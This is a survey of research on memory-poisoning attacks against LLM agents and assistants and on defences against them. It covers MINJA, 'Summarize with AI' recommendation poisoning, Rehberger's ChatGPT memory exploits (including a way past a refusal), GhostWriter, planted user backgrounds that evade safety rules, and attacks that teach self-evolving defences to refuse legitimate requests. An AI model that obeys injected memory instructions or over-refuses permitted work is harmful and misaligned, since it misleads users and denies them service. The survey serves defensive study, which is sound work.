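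Victims would notice some of these attacks more easily than others. The exam attack shifts the answer by four letters, so B becomes F, which isn't one of the question's four options. A shopper can see that the agent has chosen the wrong product, but a doctor may have no way to tell that a weight or a dose belongs to somebody else.

Performance on questions that didn't involve the victim fell by less than two percentage points on average in the hospital and shopping tests, and by ten points in the exam test. A general quality check would probably miss the attack on a hospital agent.

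The attack also filled a large part of the memory. EHRAgent saved every exchange, and each attack question on MIMIC-III went through five versions, so fifteen questions could leave about 75 records alongside 54 honest ones. An account that produced more than half of a hospital's stored records should be easy to spot if the system logs who wrote each one.

### When honest records get in the way

The system retrieves only a few records for each question (four in EHRAgent's case), so honest records can displace false ones. Dong and colleagues tested this on three pairs per dataset by raising the number of honest questions from 25 to 100 without changing the number of attack questions. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU, and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the shopping test with GPT-4o.

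Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and differ little between patients. A genuine record about another patient can then match the doctor's question as well as the false record about patient A does. A drug or product name probably makes a question more distinctive, so genuine records about other things are less likely to match it as well.

In a real hospital, staff would often have asked about patient A before the attacker did. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They tried 50 wordings of the indication prompt with one victim-target pair and one question, about the length of a patient's last stay in intensive care. In some runs the memory started empty, and in others it already held six correct records, two of them about the victim.

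| Starting memory | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six correct records nearly stopped the attack when the system retrieved three records per question. Using four attack questions instead of two made little difference. When the system retrieved more records per question, it retrieved the false ones again and attack success rose. An operator who increases retrieval to give an agent more information may therefore also make it easier to poison.

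This is partly because the system measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Suppose a doctor asks "When was patient A admitted?" and the memory contains the genuine question "When was patient A discharged?" Their distance is eight. If a false record contains the doctor's exact question followed by 80 characters of added text, its distance is 80, so the genuine record ranks well ahead of it.

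The ranking would reverse if the attacker removed all the added text, because the distance would then be zero. In Sunil and colleagues' examples, the shortened prompt still contains the claim that one patient's data is under another's number. Their version of the attack therefore seems to stop before the step that makes a false record look like an ordinary question, and it was probably weaker than the original.

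Correct records also seem to help after retrieval. When the system retrieved ten records, GPT-4o-mini received a false one every time, according to the study's figures, but it gave the wrong patient's data in only 38% of tests, compared with 62% when the memory had started empty. In some of the other tests, the model probably followed the correct records.

### Comparing the two studies

The two papers use "injection success" for different things. Sunil and colleagues report that it fell from 100% to about 27% for GPT-4o-mini once the memory contained correct records. Their explanation suggests that they counted how often a false record was retrieved for the victim's question. For Llama, they describe the same measure as acceptance into memory and report 99.95%. Neither model's figures are comparable with the 98.2% in the original study.

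It is clearer to treat the attack as three steps:

attack success = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved).

This assumes that the agent doesn't make the planned mistake for some other reason. Results from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, show why the last two steps need separate measurements. With the Letta memory system and the model GLM-5.3-Flash, poisoned records came up every time, but the attack reached its goal in only 15% of cases. With GPT-5.6-Luna, they came up less often, 72% of the time, but the attack succeeded in 46% of cases, so the model followed about 64% of the records it received.

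Dong and colleagues provide broader evidence because they tested several agents and dozens of pairs. Their main weakness is that they included no honest records about the victim. Sunil and colleagues included such records but tested only one pair and one question, with smaller models and apparently a weaker attack. It is also unclear how many trials they used to calculate their percentages, since 6.67% of 50 trials would be 3.3 successes. The fall from 62% to 7% is large enough to take seriously, but it could be much smaller with a fully shortened attack or another way of measuring similarity.

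Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital with millions of stored records would be very hard to attack, but that depends on what the records are about. A million records about other patients might protect patient A, as they did on MIMIC-III, or have almost no effect, as on eICU. An attacker could also choose a newly admitted patient or a rarely prescribed drug that the memory doesn't cover yet. Neither study ran the most informative experiment, which would be to test the full attack on many pairs in a memory that already holds correct answers about each victim.

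The choice of model also makes a large difference. In *MIND*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA on exam questions and found injection rates of 92% for DeepSeek-V4, 77% for GPT-4o-mini, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3% for Qwen3 8B. The strongest of the four models was the easiest to poison, perhaps because it followed the attacker's instructions most reliably.

*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) reports that MINJA had an attack success rate of only 5.7%, plus or minus 3.8 points, in a test with Gemini 3.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. But the same paper introduces a newer memory attack that succeeded 58% of the time in that test, so MINJA's low score doesn't mean the agent was safe from memory poisoning.

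### Detectors that look for suspicious questions

Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether each question was malicious. They used one prompt tailored to the hospital agent, about claims that one person's data is under another's name, and a more general prompt about any potential risk.

| Test | Attack questions caught by tailored prompt | Attack questions caught by general prompt | Honest questions flagged by general prompt |
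|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| RAP | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Exam agent | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The tailored prompt worked very well against the attack it was designed to stop but caught nothing on the other two agents. The general prompt caught some attacks on all three agents, but it would have blocked two-thirds of the legitimate questions on MIMIC-III.

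Even the eICU result would be hard to use in practice. Suppose ten of every 10,000 questions are attacks. At the rates in the table, the general prompt would catch about nine of them and flag about 600 honest questions. Staff would have to review about 67 alarms for each attack caught.

Dong and colleagues don't report how many honest questions the tailored prompt flagged. Hospitals sometimes merge duplicate patient records, so an honest user could have a good reason to tell the agent that one patient's data is now under another number. A detector whose only input is the question can't check whether this is true.

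Progressive shortening is another problem for these detectors because the last version of an attack question is a normal question. The detector has to catch the earlier versions before they leave records for the later ones to build on. Checking the stored records instead may not be enough either. Dong and colleagues compared the embeddings of false and honest records and found them too mixed together for a simple similarity filter to separate.

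A detector can catch more attacks by reading a user's requests in order. Liu and colleagues tested a detector that uses a small language model to judge the whole series. It cut injection success with DeepSeek-V4 from 92% to 1.4%, but raised the average time per question from 3.9 to 9.8 seconds. A filter that looks for unnatural text left injection success at 88%. The main comparison doesn't include false positive rates, so it is unclear how often the detector would reject honest users.

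Attackers may be able to spread the false influence across several questions that work together but look harmless individually. *MemIncept*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes such an attack and reports that both automated filters and people found the questions difficult to flag.

### A trust score that trusted the attacker

Sunil and colleagues built a defence that gives each new record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score starts as a language model's assessment of the answer, and further checks adjust it, including searches for dangerous code and for phrases typical of known attacks. The system stores only records with a high enough score. Scores decline as records age, and the system ignores records whose scores fall below a threshold.

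The defence was tested against 101 attack questions. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the scoring stage, and the system rejected all of them, including the honest ones. This kept out every false record but left the agent with no memory to use. Only two of the 23 records came from attack questions, so this run provides little evidence about how well the score separates false records from honest ones.

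With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with the maximum score of 1.0. Of these, 54 were poisoned. The retrieval threshold of 0.5 would not have filtered out any of them.

The same model served as both the agent and its guard in each run, so a claim the agent accepted was likely to pass the guard too. The 54 poisoned records also contained a word on the defence's own list of warning signs, so the keyword check either didn't run or was given too little weight. The scoring could even compare answers with the correct ones from the dataset, which a real hospital couldn't do.

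Reducing trust with age could make matters worse. If a record's trust score starts at 1.0 and halves every 30 days, a false record saved this morning still scores about 1.0 this afternoon, while a correct record from 90 days ago scores 0.125. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would use the false record and ignore the correct one. Relatedly, Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant records just before the victim uses the agent.

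Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a claimed change of patient number against a database that users can't alter. Like Copilot's check of stored facts against code, this works only for claims that a record can disprove. In this case, the agent could look up whether patient A still has a separate file.

### Separate memories and what they cost

If every user has a separate memory, an attacker's questions create false records that only the attacker will see. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 all tie long-term memory to an individual user. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting is about using data for training. MINJA is therefore mainly a threat to agents shared by a team or an organisation.

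Separation also prevents accidental mix-ups between users. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent applies one user's reasonable instruction to someone else. For example, one user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this and later gives a wrong count to a colleague who meant the calendar year. Such instructions changed 57% to 71% of later answers in tests on EHRAgent and an agent for a shared Slack workspace. Yang and colleagues chose instructions and later questions that were likely to conflict, so the rate in normal use would be lower. But on the eICU dataset, 98% of the resulting failures were wrong answers rather than visible errors, so users might not notice them.

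They also tried having a language model remove personal instructions before saving a record. This reduced the problem from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. EHRAgent's records include program code, and the cleaning changed the surrounding text but left the old instruction in the code. A MINJA record might survive in the same way, since its code still searches for patient B after the sentence explaining why is deleted.

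In Lin and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, an operator could stop one user's entries from reaching another by splitting the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owns each result before passing it to the model. *AIM* (2026) enforces this separation in the search index, so the system can't retrieve another user's private memories whatever the model does. This is safer than retrieving everything and telling the model whose notes to ignore.

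Some attacks are still possible when each user's memory is isolated. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could take over another person's account. That is much harder than asking questions, and each stolen account gives access to only one person's memory. Gao and colleagues warn that isolation between users doesn't cover the outside tools an agent calls. Web pages and links can also add false entries to a single user's memory.

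The main drawback of separate memories is that one user's agent can't learn from another's experience. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, using a system that shares general procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. On a benchmark of website tasks, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across four models, compared with separate memories. The gains on two other benchmarks, for personal services and coding, ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

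Those gains on website tasks were for users with no earlier experience of the site. When about half of the tasks involved a site that the user's own agent already had experience with, the gain fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When nearly all of them did, it disappeared. Separate memories therefore disadvantage new users the most, and a hospital could reduce that disadvantage by giving every new account a set of examples that staff have checked.

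Shared memory also spreads poor work. Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with recordings of an agent's own attempts, which contained more mistakes. Performance fell 5.9 points with shared memory and 1.5 points with separate memories, enough to cancel the benefit of sharing. They didn't test deliberate poisoning, where the errors are chosen to do harm.

Sharing preferences as well as procedures brought no consistent benefit. Some agents applied another user's preferences even though the system had labelled whose they were and told the agents not to use them. Labelling other users' preferences is therefore a weak substitute for keeping them out of the search.

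Sharing only procedures might stop the patient attack, because Hu and colleagues instruct the model to replace specific details with general descriptions before it shares a lesson. That step would probably remove a claim about patient A, but it might leave in a false general rule, such as advice to skip a dosage check, because the rule looks like the procedures the system is meant to share.

Organisations that need a shared memory could also limit how many retrieved records come from one user. If EHRAgent accepted at most one of its four examples from any one account, a single attacker could no longer supply all of them. The limit would work best where creating extra accounts is difficult, as it should be in a hospital, but it would do little to protect someone asking a question that only the attacker had asked before. None of these studies tested such a limit.

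Shared memory has problems beyond poisoning. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents on 91 long episodes involving several people, checking whether they gave useful answers, respected access rules and forgot information on request. Improving one of these tended to worsen another, and the paper concludes that current agents are far from reliable enough for shared use in institutions.

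## Personal assistants: false entries in saved memory

Giving each user a separate memory keeps out other users' questions, but false entries can still arrive through the links, web pages and emails that the user's assistant reads. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to get people's AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources. Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure whether any recommendations changed. Laboratory studies from the same year show that a planted entry can change what an assistant says and does in later conversations, though how often this happens varies widely between models. Many assistants let users view and delete saved entries, but this only helps users who check them.

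### From a button to a recommendation

Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. It usually starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page:

1. The company behind the page attaches a link to the button. The link contains the address of an AI assistant and a prompt that the company has written.
2. A visitor clicks the button. The visitor's own assistant opens with the prompt already in the input box and starts to answer it.
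3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page. It also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. The visitor gets the summary. If the assistant follows the second request too, it saves an entry about the company.
5. Weeks later, the visitor asks for a recommendation in a new conversation. The assistant loads the entry, which may lead it to favour the company.

Some prompts contained instructions to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy, including product features. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security company.

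### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries. Some later accounts confuse the number of prompts with the number of companies. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), for example, lists the number of companies as over 50.

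The count shows that ordinary companies are trying this, but not how common it is. A single prompt could appear in one email or a million, and the sample misses buttons on web pages that nobody linked to by email. Microsoft also found free code and website plugins that add these buttons, marketed as a way to get AI assistants to cite a site more often. More companies will probably try the method while it is so cheap, whether or not it works.

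There is much less evidence about the effects. Microsoft demonstrated the method on a fictional website, and the assistant saved the entry. But Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask the same product questions from accounts with and without the entry, and compare how often the assistant recommended the company.

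### Searching for the links

Microsoft published searches that security staff can run on their organisation's emails, Teams messages and records of clicked links. Each search finds links to well-known assistants, decodes the prompt inside, and flags it if it contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

This search takes little effort and should catch links built from the current templates, but it would miss them if a company expressed the same request with synonyms or in another language. Microsoft notes that every prompt it found contained wording that this search would catch. If Microsoft used a similar search to find them, the method partly explains that pattern, and the count of 50 leaves out prompts with other wording.

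The search would also flag harmless links, such as one that asks for a summary of an article whose web address includes the word "future". A match shows only that someone received or clicked a link. Somebody has to read the saved entries to find out whether an assistant's memory changed.

### Whose request is it?

The prompt is entered through the user's account, in the box where the user types, after the user clicks. It therefore appears to be the user's request, although a company wrote it. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's screenshots, in which the assistant recorded the fictional site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice even though the user had never expressed that preference.

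One common protection is to distinguish the user's instructions from outside content, as Copilot tries to do. This helps when someone hides a command in a web page, but it is less useful here because Copilot receives the company's words as the user's instruction.

The button mentions only a summary, and the assistant may already be answering by the time the user could read the rest of the prompt. This weakens any argument by the company that the prompt is visible and the user chose to click. The assistant's website receives the prompt as part of the link, so the assistant could record that the prompt came from a link and save nothing from it until the user agrees, whatever the wording.

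### Rehberger's demonstrations on ChatGPT

Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in May 2024 that outside content could write to ChatGPT's memory. His blog post, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, describes three routes: a Google document in a connected account, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked. ChatGPT at first refused to follow instructions in a web page to save anything, but Rehberger got around this a few times by combining the instruction with another task or delaying it until a later message.

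According to Techzine, ChatGPT saved false memories, including that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. Rehberger could also add dozens of entries at once or delete every existing one. He reported the problem to OpenAI, which closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

He then planted an entry that made ChatGPT's Mac app send everything in the user's later chats to his server. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* says that OpenAI closed this leak in September 2024, but that websites and documents could still add memories. The demonstrations proved that the attack was possible on a real product but didn't measure how often it would work.

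### Entries that take effect later

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how well delayed attacks worked on six models. They hid requests to save a false memory about the user in news articles, legal filings, computer code and other documents, making 700 combinations of document and memory. In 500, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personality, such as a favourite brand of drink. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as always uploading exported files to a certain outside address.

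The attacker used one reusable template for all of them. It was developed by using one language model to propose wordings and another to explain why the failed ones hadn't worked.

To test later conversations separately, the researchers put false memories into a store with genuine ones, removed the original document and asked new questions. When a question was on a related subject, the system loaded the false memory at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often the injection succeeded when the model itself decided what to save, and how often the model acted on a false memory that the system had loaded for a related question.

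| Model | Saved, preferences | Saved, actions | Acted on, preferences | Acted on, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 89% | 85% | 80% |

A model that rarely saves false entries may still act on the ones already in its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 7% of the false memories about actions, but acted on 60% of those it later received. Caution when saving would therefore do little to protect a user whose memory already contained a false entry. The software around the model also affects what it saves. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

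Over the whole sequence, the attack worked in 41% to 74% of related conversations about preferences and in 3% to 66% of related conversations about actions. It worked in at most 5% of unrelated conversations. *Hidden in Memory* gives a headline range of 60% to 89% for actions, which covers only cases in which the system had loaded the false memory. The paper's conference abstract describes this range as a share of successful injections, which is a different measure.

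Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. All of these attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the method also works on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

### Instructions that tell the model to be careful

The simplest defence is to tell the assistant not to save memories at the request of outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain version of this instruction and one that an automated process had refined against attacks. They also tried marking where outside text begins and ends and adding a strict reminder not to save anything from it. The table gives injection success rates for memories about preferences, first for the original attack and then for a version developed against the defence.

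| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 97%, 93% | 95%, 90% | 21%, 7% | 87%, 99% |
| Refined instruction | 0%, 3% | 1%, 15% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 65% |
| Markers and reminder | 70%, 84% | 5%, 5% | 0%, 0% | 5%, 3% |
| Markers and plain instruction | 16%, 26% | 2%, 3% | 0%, 0% | 3%, 3% |

No single defence was best for every model. The refined instruction protected GPT-5.4 well but failed on Kimi once the attacker adapted, while markers protected Kimi and did little for GPT-5.4. Operators would have to test a defence on their own model, against attackers who know about the defence, and probably repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

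Detectors also had some success. A language model that scanned documents before the assistant read them was good at locating the hidden requests. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could usually distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones, but using these classifiers requires access to the model's internals.

### GhostWriter

An attacker can reach a particular person's assistant directly by email. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack called GhostWriter on assistants that handle email and calendars. In one example, an outside attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague of the user has a new email address. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

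The attacker can't see the user's memory or requests but can guess what people typically ask. The paper's method sorts a public collection of office emails by topic, then rewords the false message until its embedding is close to those of emails on the relevant topic. This makes the assistant more likely to load the message when the user asks about that topic.

The tests covered 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models, and each assistant began with memories of a simulated working week. The false information entered memory in about 98% of tests, and the assistants acted on it about 60% of the time. The paper describes the 60% figure as the rate after retrieval, so the share of emails that succeeded from start to finish may be slightly lower. The least vulnerable system treated its memories as examples of past work instead of facts, and acted on the false ones 28% to 63% of the time,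 depending on the model.

A week of legitimate memories didn't prevent the attack. *MemoryDojo* likewise reports that poisoned material still worked when it arrived halfway through a series of sessions, after the memory had filled with other entries.

Polite wording made GhostWriter much harder to detect. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for hidden instructions, it caught 85% of the messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A specialised filter caught none of either kind. Microsoft's keyword search works differently but shares the weakness of relying on how attackers currently write.

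Some poisoned text contains no commands, so a filter that looks for them finds nothing. In *MEMORY Wins All*, a paper for a conference next year, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027) planted opinions in ordinary-looking social media comments. For the attack to work, the user must first install the attacker's comment-summarising add-on, which picks out the planted comments and saves them to memory. The paper's proposed defence checks entries as they enter memory and catches 82.1% of the planted ones, but wrongly flags 5.6% of honest entries.

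### Deciding what an assistant may save

Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, which checks entries before the assistant saves them and can check them again before it uses them. A language model scores each proposed entry, and a fixed formula makes most of the decision. The middle of three versions calculates

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

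and saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and risk is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0.1 for contact information. The origin score is 1.0 for something the user said and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

An instruction in an untrusted email has a risk of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the filter rejects it. The colleague's false address has a risk of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, because the formula rates contact details as nearly harmless. If the model rates the address as essential for later, its usefulness score is at least 0.6 and the filter saves it. This may help explain why the middle version still let through at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

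In the strictest version, one model scores each entry on seven questions, including whether the entry could redirect messages, leak information or lead to unauthorised actions. A bad score on that question is enough to reject the entry. A second model then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. This version admitted an average of 15% of attacks with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that handled the checklist poorly.

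Adding the second check, on entries about to be used, cut the complete attack's success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and about 20% for Llama. The assistants' performance on office tasks fell only slightly. However, the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the formula's weights by intuition. The results for Kimi in *Hidden in Memory* show how much protection can be lost when an attacker adapts.

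### Users who plant a false background

Users can also plant entries in their own assistant's memory to get around its safety rules. The user first mentions a harmless-sounding role, hobby or project, which the assistant saves. When the user later makes a harmful request that fits this background, the assistant may take the saved entry as evidence of good intentions. If it complies, other people may be harmed, and the operator has an assistant that breaks its safety rules.

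In June 2026, *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) tested this with six models and four memory systems. It reports that assistants complied with an average of 3.9% of harmful requests without memory and about 18% to 25% when they had the planted background. The averages from the paper's detailed results are slightly different, at 3.1% without memory and 19% to 23% with it, but the increase is large either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with none of the requests without memory and roughly a fifth with it.

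Checking where the entry came from doesn't help here, because it did come from the user. The background it describes may even be true. A nurse's questions about dangerous doses are reasonable partly because of the job, and an assistant usually can't check whether someone is a nurse.

Zhang and colleagues propose MemGate, a small neural network that sits between the memory search and the language model. For each question, it multiplies every number in a memory's embedding by a value between 0 and 1, to weaken features that make the memory look relevant when it shouldn't affect the answer. The system then reranks the memories. Suppose a question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a planted memory has (0.8, 0, 0.6), so their similarity is 0.64. If MemGate multiplies only the memory's first number by 0.1, the similarity falls to about 0.11 after rescaling, and other memories will probably rank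 above it.

With GPT-4o-mini and the personal agent OpenClaw, MemGate reduced compliance with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%. The score on a test of useful memory rose from 38.9 to 40.8. But MemGate reorders memories without deleting any, so a planted entry might still reach the model if the store contains little else. The tests also used a fixed set of requests, but a real user could keep rewording the background until it worked.

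### Memory that users can inspect

Rehberger and Microsoft advise people to review what their assistants have saved and delete anything suspicious. When Rehberger ran his tests, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice that users could click to see the change. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists saved memories in its settings, where users can remove single entries or turn the feature off.

Reviewing saved entries works well for catching an absurd one, such as a false age of 102. A note that the user prefers a certain website is easier to overlook, and the user may not remember whether it is true. Users also have to check the list, and Microsoft says that they may not realise anything is wrong and wouldn't know how to check if they did. Someone who reviews the list once a month could leave a false entry active for weeks. The 2026 experiments mostly used simulated users, so they don't show how many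 false entries real people would catch. Review doesn't help against a false background that the user planted, because the same user is checking the list.

Asking for confirmation before saving would catch some false entries earlier, but a carelessly designed check can fail. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes a document with a hidden instruction to save an exemption from two-step login if the user says "yes", "ok" or "sure". The assistant summarises the document and asks an ordinary question, the user says yes, and the assistant saves the exemption. A separate confirmation box could prevent this if it showed the exact entry and where it came from. For a "Summarize with AI" button, the box might show that the instruction to prefer a company came from a link on that company's own website.

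People will probably stop reading confirmation boxes if they see too many. An assistant that saves ten entries a week would ask for confirmation 520 times a year if it asked about every entry, but 26 times if it asked only about the riskiest 5%. Roy and Basu (2026) propose a similar filter in *MemSentry*. It accepts an entry, sends it for review or quarantines it, depending on the source, the content, how many parts of the system the entry could affect, and whether it would weaken security. The best of four versions sorted 91.7% of entries correctly, and all four detected every outside entry that belonged in quarantine. A filter designed around security might still accept a company's request to be a preferred source, because such a request can bias a recommendation without weakening any security setting.

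## Agents and defences that write their own rules

Filters on saved memory look for false or suspicious text, but an agent can also learn a harmful lesson from something that really happened. In November 2026 Noor and Jiang demonstrated this on a security system that writes rules after attacks. After one genuine attack, the system kept blocking that attack, but the agent it protected also refused many legitimate requests. Testing new rules on legitimate requests repaired much of the damage. Some products already offer expiry dates and human approval, but there is little evidence on how well either would work against this problem.

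### How the defence learns

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, built a system (SED for short) that protects an agent without retraining the model.

1. Before each task, SED picks up to three stored rules that resemble the request and adds them to the agent's instructions, along with any broader rules that cover them.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A language model acting as a judge reads the full record and decides whether the agent did any harm.
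4. If it did, a model writes new rules, each stating when it applies, what to look for and how to respond.
5. SED files each rule with related ones and sometimes merges several into a broader rule.

SED doesn't store records of harmless tasks, so the model that writes a rule has an example of what went wrong but no example of a similar, harmless request.

On AgentDojo, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the SED defence cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 49% to 0.42% without lowering performance on ordinary tasks.

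### One attack, one over-broad rule

Noor and Jiang attacked SED in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, using a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The attacker in this setting controls only some of the text that the agent reads while working for someone else. A good rule learned from the attack would refuse membership changes requested by untrusted content, but SED sometimes wrote a rule that treated all membership changes as unsafe.

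The attacker doesn't need to write a false record. The agent did add the outsider, the judge correctly flagged this, and SED wrote the rule itself. As with the real spam that poisoned SpamBayes, the label is correct, but the system learns something harmful from it.

To measure the damage, Noor and Jiang gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks in each of ten runs. The agent used Nemotron, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. In the comparison runs, SED had already learned from a different attack, so the difference in results came from the planted episode rather than from having rules. The agent completed all 50 tasks in the comparison runs but only 18 in the poisoned runs, each of which included at least one wrongful refusal.

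A second set of ten runs gave a success rate of 52% instead of 36%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The tasks also cover only one kind of request in one workspace. But one episode was enough, and more episodes didn't broaden the rule. Later harmless use raised the success rate to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and still interfered with requests to add several people at once.

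### Why the damage is easy to miss

After the poisoning, the hidden instruction failed in all 60 attempts, and the agent still completed every unrelated task. An operator who counted blocked attacks would see a perfect record. The overall task success rate might not show much either. If membership requests make up 5% of an agent's work, a fall from 100% to 36% on those requests lowers the overall rate by only 3.2 percentage points. The fall is an availability failure, but the refusals may look like the defence working correctly.

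Le and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem in their own tests, where a library of 14 rules learned from 11 harmful episodes raised wrongful refusals on a set of harmless tasks from 0% to 5.1%. They warned that over-restrictive rules could accumulate.

SED also wrote such rules without an attacker, after the judge objected to harmless actions such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone authorised to read it. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens. An operator who finds an over-broad rule would need the record of the original episode to tell whether an attack or a mistake by the judge caused it.

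### What stopped the attack

In 16 attempts across Slack and a simulated bank, Nemotron obeyed the hidden instruction 15 times and gpt-oss-120b 13 times. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never obeyed it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. This limits the attack, but the agents that most need a defence like SED are also the most vulnerable to it.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED, and all failed. For example, they planted ten fake receipts and audit logs claiming that a harmful action had succeeded. The judge accepted none of them, apparently because it relied on what the agent had done. It also detected the harm in all three tests that split it across several innocent-looking steps. The tests were few, but they suggest that the weak point is turning a correct judgement into a general rule.

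### Teaching an agent to be too careful

Ordinary users can exploit the same step in agents that learn how to do tasks. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) submitted ten cases through normal conversation. Each described a disaster that supposedly followed from handling a situation in the usual way. In one example, an agent books a beach holiday without checking the weather and a hurricane strands the traveller, while another trip ends in a blizzard. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before every booking, even for a flight to an indoor business meeting.

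With GPT-4o, the attack reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 91% to 40%. On tasks with tools, the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9, which costs the operator money even when the agent finishes the job. The paper describes the cases as locally correct, but the disasters are invented. Removing them cut attack success on the maths problems from 59% to 15%. The attack also had little effect when most of the cases in a learning batch were ordinary.

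An agent can also learn a skill that misbehaves only when a later task contains a trigger. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies attackers who try to create such a skill by submitting tasks with reference answers they have chosen.

### Five ways to bend a lesson

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five points at which someone could interfere with a lesson. The table illustrates them with an agent that learns when to give refunds without a receipt. The last two columns show the range of attack success rates across six models, first when the models chose from listed actions and then when they answered in their own words.

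| What changes | Refund example | Listed actions | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Someone writes "never ask for a receipt" straight into memory | 20–91% | 48–96% |
| Evidence | Invented cases show such refunds going well | 19–79% | 25–83% |
| Scope | Real cases from trusted customers appear to apply to everyone | 47–71% | 52–75% |
| Selection | The agent keeps only the real cases that went well | 52–84% | 66–91% |
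| Order | The agent learns from the same real cases in a different sequence | 37–95% | 43–91% |

The last three do not need false records. The weakest result for selection was still above 50%, so checking that each experience is genuine would leave a large gap in the defence.

These rates count only questions that a model answered properly both with no memory and with clean memory. Pan and colleagues stress that the rates measure vulnerability under controlled conditions, not how common such attacks are or how easily they would succeed in a deployed product. The researchers set the selection and order themselves, whereas a real attacker would need some way to influence them. Each model also had its own set of eligible questions, so the results can't be used to rank the models by safety.

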